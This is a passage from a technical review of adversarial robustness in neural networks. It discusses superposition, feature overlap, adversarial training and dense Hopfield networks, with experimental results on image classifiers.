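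The same effect appeared in ResNet-18 networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST, and the first five classes from the last five in CIFAR-10. Networks trained on all ten labels, whose scores were combined into two classes, kept more accuracy under $\ell_2$ PGD attacks than networks trained directly on the two classes.

In kernel ridge regression, finer labels would make no difference to such a comparison. The fitted scores are a linear function of the labels, so adding the five scores for one class and subtracting the other five gives exactly the function that one would get by training on labels of $\pm1$ with the same kernel and penalty. Any benefit from finer labels under the square loss must therefore come from changes in the features. (With the logistic loss the scores are not linear in the labels, so a kernel machine could benefit too.)

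### Features that share directions

Feature averaging merges several features into one direction. A network can also give each feature its own direction but have the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Here a feature is a meaningful property of the input that a layer represents by a direction in its activations, not an eigenvector of a kernel matrix.

A layer with $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. If it represents more than $m$ features, their directions cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly changes the values the network computes for some others. This does little harm when few features are active at once, but an attacker can change many features slightly and choose the signs so that the errors add up.

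If $n$ features have directions of length 1 that spread evenly over the $m$ dimensions, one can calculate how much the attacker gains. The value that the network reads for a feature then changes by up to

$$\sqrt{n/m}$$

times the length of the perturbation, if the read-out is linear. With 100 features in 20 dimensions the factor is 2.2, and without superposition it is 1. A negative bias and a ReLU can suppress small errors, but a coordinated perturbation can exceed the threshold.

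*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this with small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The sparser the features in the training data, the more of them the network stores and the more their directions overlap. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks at different levels of sparsity and attacked each with a perturbation of 10% of the average input length. The attacks caused more reconstruction error in networks with more superposition. The error dipped when features formed pairs with opposite directions, so the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of overlap.

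Changing sparsity also changes the data on which one measures robustness. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should, if anything, make the networks look more robust, because fewer output-layer ReLUs are active. A more serious limitation is that they measured reconstruction error, which can be large without changing the predicted class.

### Superposition in classifiers

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses a classification task in which the correct label can be computed after any perturbation. Each input coordinate provides evidence for one of $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input into $m$ dimensions and then produces $k$ scores. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the predicted class but not the correct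 one.

If $W_e$ is the compressing matrix and $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the read-out directions for the original and target classes, the best $\ell_2$ perturbation is proportional to

$$W_e^\top(w_b - w_a).$$

An input coordinate unrelated to either class still changes if its direction overlaps with $w_b - w_a$. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the ones this formula predicts for six classes in two dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This agreement is weak evidence for superposition, because PGD follows the gradient of the difference between two scores in any linear model.

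A better test is to remove the bottleneck by setting $m = k$. The network then learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples at any budget. With $m$ fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes grew. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to be perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not perturb its inputs.

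Superposition can also help explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. In the same task, 5% of attacks transferred between networks with different random initializations when the inputs were uncorrelated. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks to arrange the classes in nearly the same way, 98% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, and inserted a bottleneck just before the final layer. From the final layer's weights they predicted which other class scores an attack would raise or lower as a side effect. These are the results for the ten classes of CIFAR-10:

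| Bottleneck dimensions | Clean accuracy | Average overlap between class directions | Correlation of predicted and actual side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Without a bottleneck, stronger weight decay had a similar effect. It reduced the effective dimension of the activations from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

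These correlations describe the form of successful attacks, not how easy they are to find. Attacks on the ten-dimensional models also succeeded, although the overlaps explain little about them. Part of the trend also comes from having few dimensions. The side effects match the prediction exactly whenever the attack moves the activations straight along $w_b - w_a$, and a movement towards the target class is much more likely to be close to that line in two dimensions than in ten.

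The large differences in clean accuracy are less of a problem, because the overlaps showed the same trend in ResNet-50 networks, whose accuracy depended less on the bottleneck.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but say they haven't shown that it is necessary. Gorton and Lewis consider it a possible primary cause. The results on infinitely wide networks count against superposition as the primary cause, at least as a general explanation. These networks have infinitely many dimensions, yet most of the interpolating networks that Fu and Wang tested on CIFAR-10 kept less than 5% accuracy under attack.

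Superposition doesn't require feature learning either, because a frozen random layer that compresses $k$ features into fewer than $k$ dimensions gives them overlapping directions. Learning controls which features overlap, and so which perturbations work and whether they transfer.

### Features learned under attack

The same control can make a network more robust. When Yadav and colleagues trained LeNet adversarially, its accuracy on KMNIST at 40/255 rose from 4.1% to 28.0%. Both versions learn features from the same images, so the difference comes from the training objective.

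In Gorton and Lewis's small reconstruction networks, adversarial training reduced superposition at a given level of sparsity. In the examples they compared, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one. They suggest that ordinary training minimises the average interference between features, while adversarial training has to limit the worst-case interference. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, which again suggests that how the features are arranged matters.

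Gorton and Lewis had no direct measure of superposition for ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders made smaller errors on networks with stronger adversarial training. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation.

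At least one other explanation is possible. If adversarial training concentrated the activations in fewer dimensions, they would also be easier to rebuild. But in the vision transformers, attacks exploited overlaps more when there were fewer effective dimensions. Measuring the effective dimension of the robust ResNets would help decide between these explanations.

They also found that, in the last stage of the network, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many dictionary entries as clean images. One-step attacks activated only 2% more than clean images, so a large increase may be typical of strong attacks but not of adversarial examples in general.

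None of this proves that the features cause the robustness, since adversarial training also changes the output layer's weights. Loo and colleagues froze the kernels of adversarially trained networks and found that ordinary training with these kernels still gave robust accuracy. This is more direct evidence, although gradient masking may have inflated that accuracy.

### Prototypes and features in dense Hopfield networks

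Dense Hopfield networks show in a simple formula how the kind of representation can affect robustness. A Hopfield network stores patterns as low points of an energy function. Its state is a list $\sigma$ of $N$ values of $\pm1$, for example the pixels of a black-and-white image, and it settles into a stored pattern by lowering its energy. In the dense version, with $p$ units interacting at a time, the energy of a large network is approximately

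$$H(\sigma) = -N\sum_\mu \left(\frac{\langle \xi^\mu, \sigma\rangle}{N}\right)^p,$$

where $\xi^\mu$ are the patterns. The original Hopfield network has $p = 2$, apart from a constant factor. Apart from scaling, each term is a polynomial kernel of degree $p$ between the state and a pattern. If the patterns are simply the training examples, the kernel machine's fixed comparison returns. Training can also adjust the patterns, and then the network learns its own points of comparison.

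At small $p$, the learned patterns tend to be features that many examples share, and the network recognises an input by combining them. At large $p$, they become prototypes, each resembling a whole example such as a handwritten digit. Krotov and Hopfield observed that networks with prototypes are more robust to adversarial examples.

Thériault and Tantari (2024), in *Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting*, analyse this with statistical mechanics. One network, the teacher, generates data from its own patterns, and a second network, the student, tries to recover them. For a student with a larger $p$ than its teacher, they derive a formula for adversarial robustness at zero temperature, where the student's fit has no random variation. The formula supports the observation that networks with more parameters tend to be more robust. A larger $p$ means many more parameters, since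 100 units have 4,950 possible pairs but 3.9 million possible groups of four. Thériault (2026), in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, uses the result to help explain why robustness depends on how the network represents its data.

The energy formula suggests one reason for the difference. A pattern that matches the state perfectly contributes 1 to the sum, and a pattern with an overlap of 0.5 contributes $0.5^p$. At $p = 2$, five such partial matches outweigh the perfect one, so an attacker can make progress by slightly increasing the overlap with many wrong patterns. At $p = 10$ it would take more than 1,024, so the attacker has little choice but to move the input a long way towards a single wrong prototype. The degree-2 polynomial kernel had the same advantage over the linear kernel on the clustered data.

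The networks can learn their patterns from data in both regimes, so the advantage of prototypes comes from what a network learns rather than from learning itself. Large values of $p$ also make attacks harder to evaluate. As with high-degree polynomial SVMs, the patterns closest to the input dominate the gradient, and most of them belong to the input's own class. A gradient attack may then miss a prototype of the wrong class that is within reach, so a fair test should also start attacks from inputs of the wrong class.
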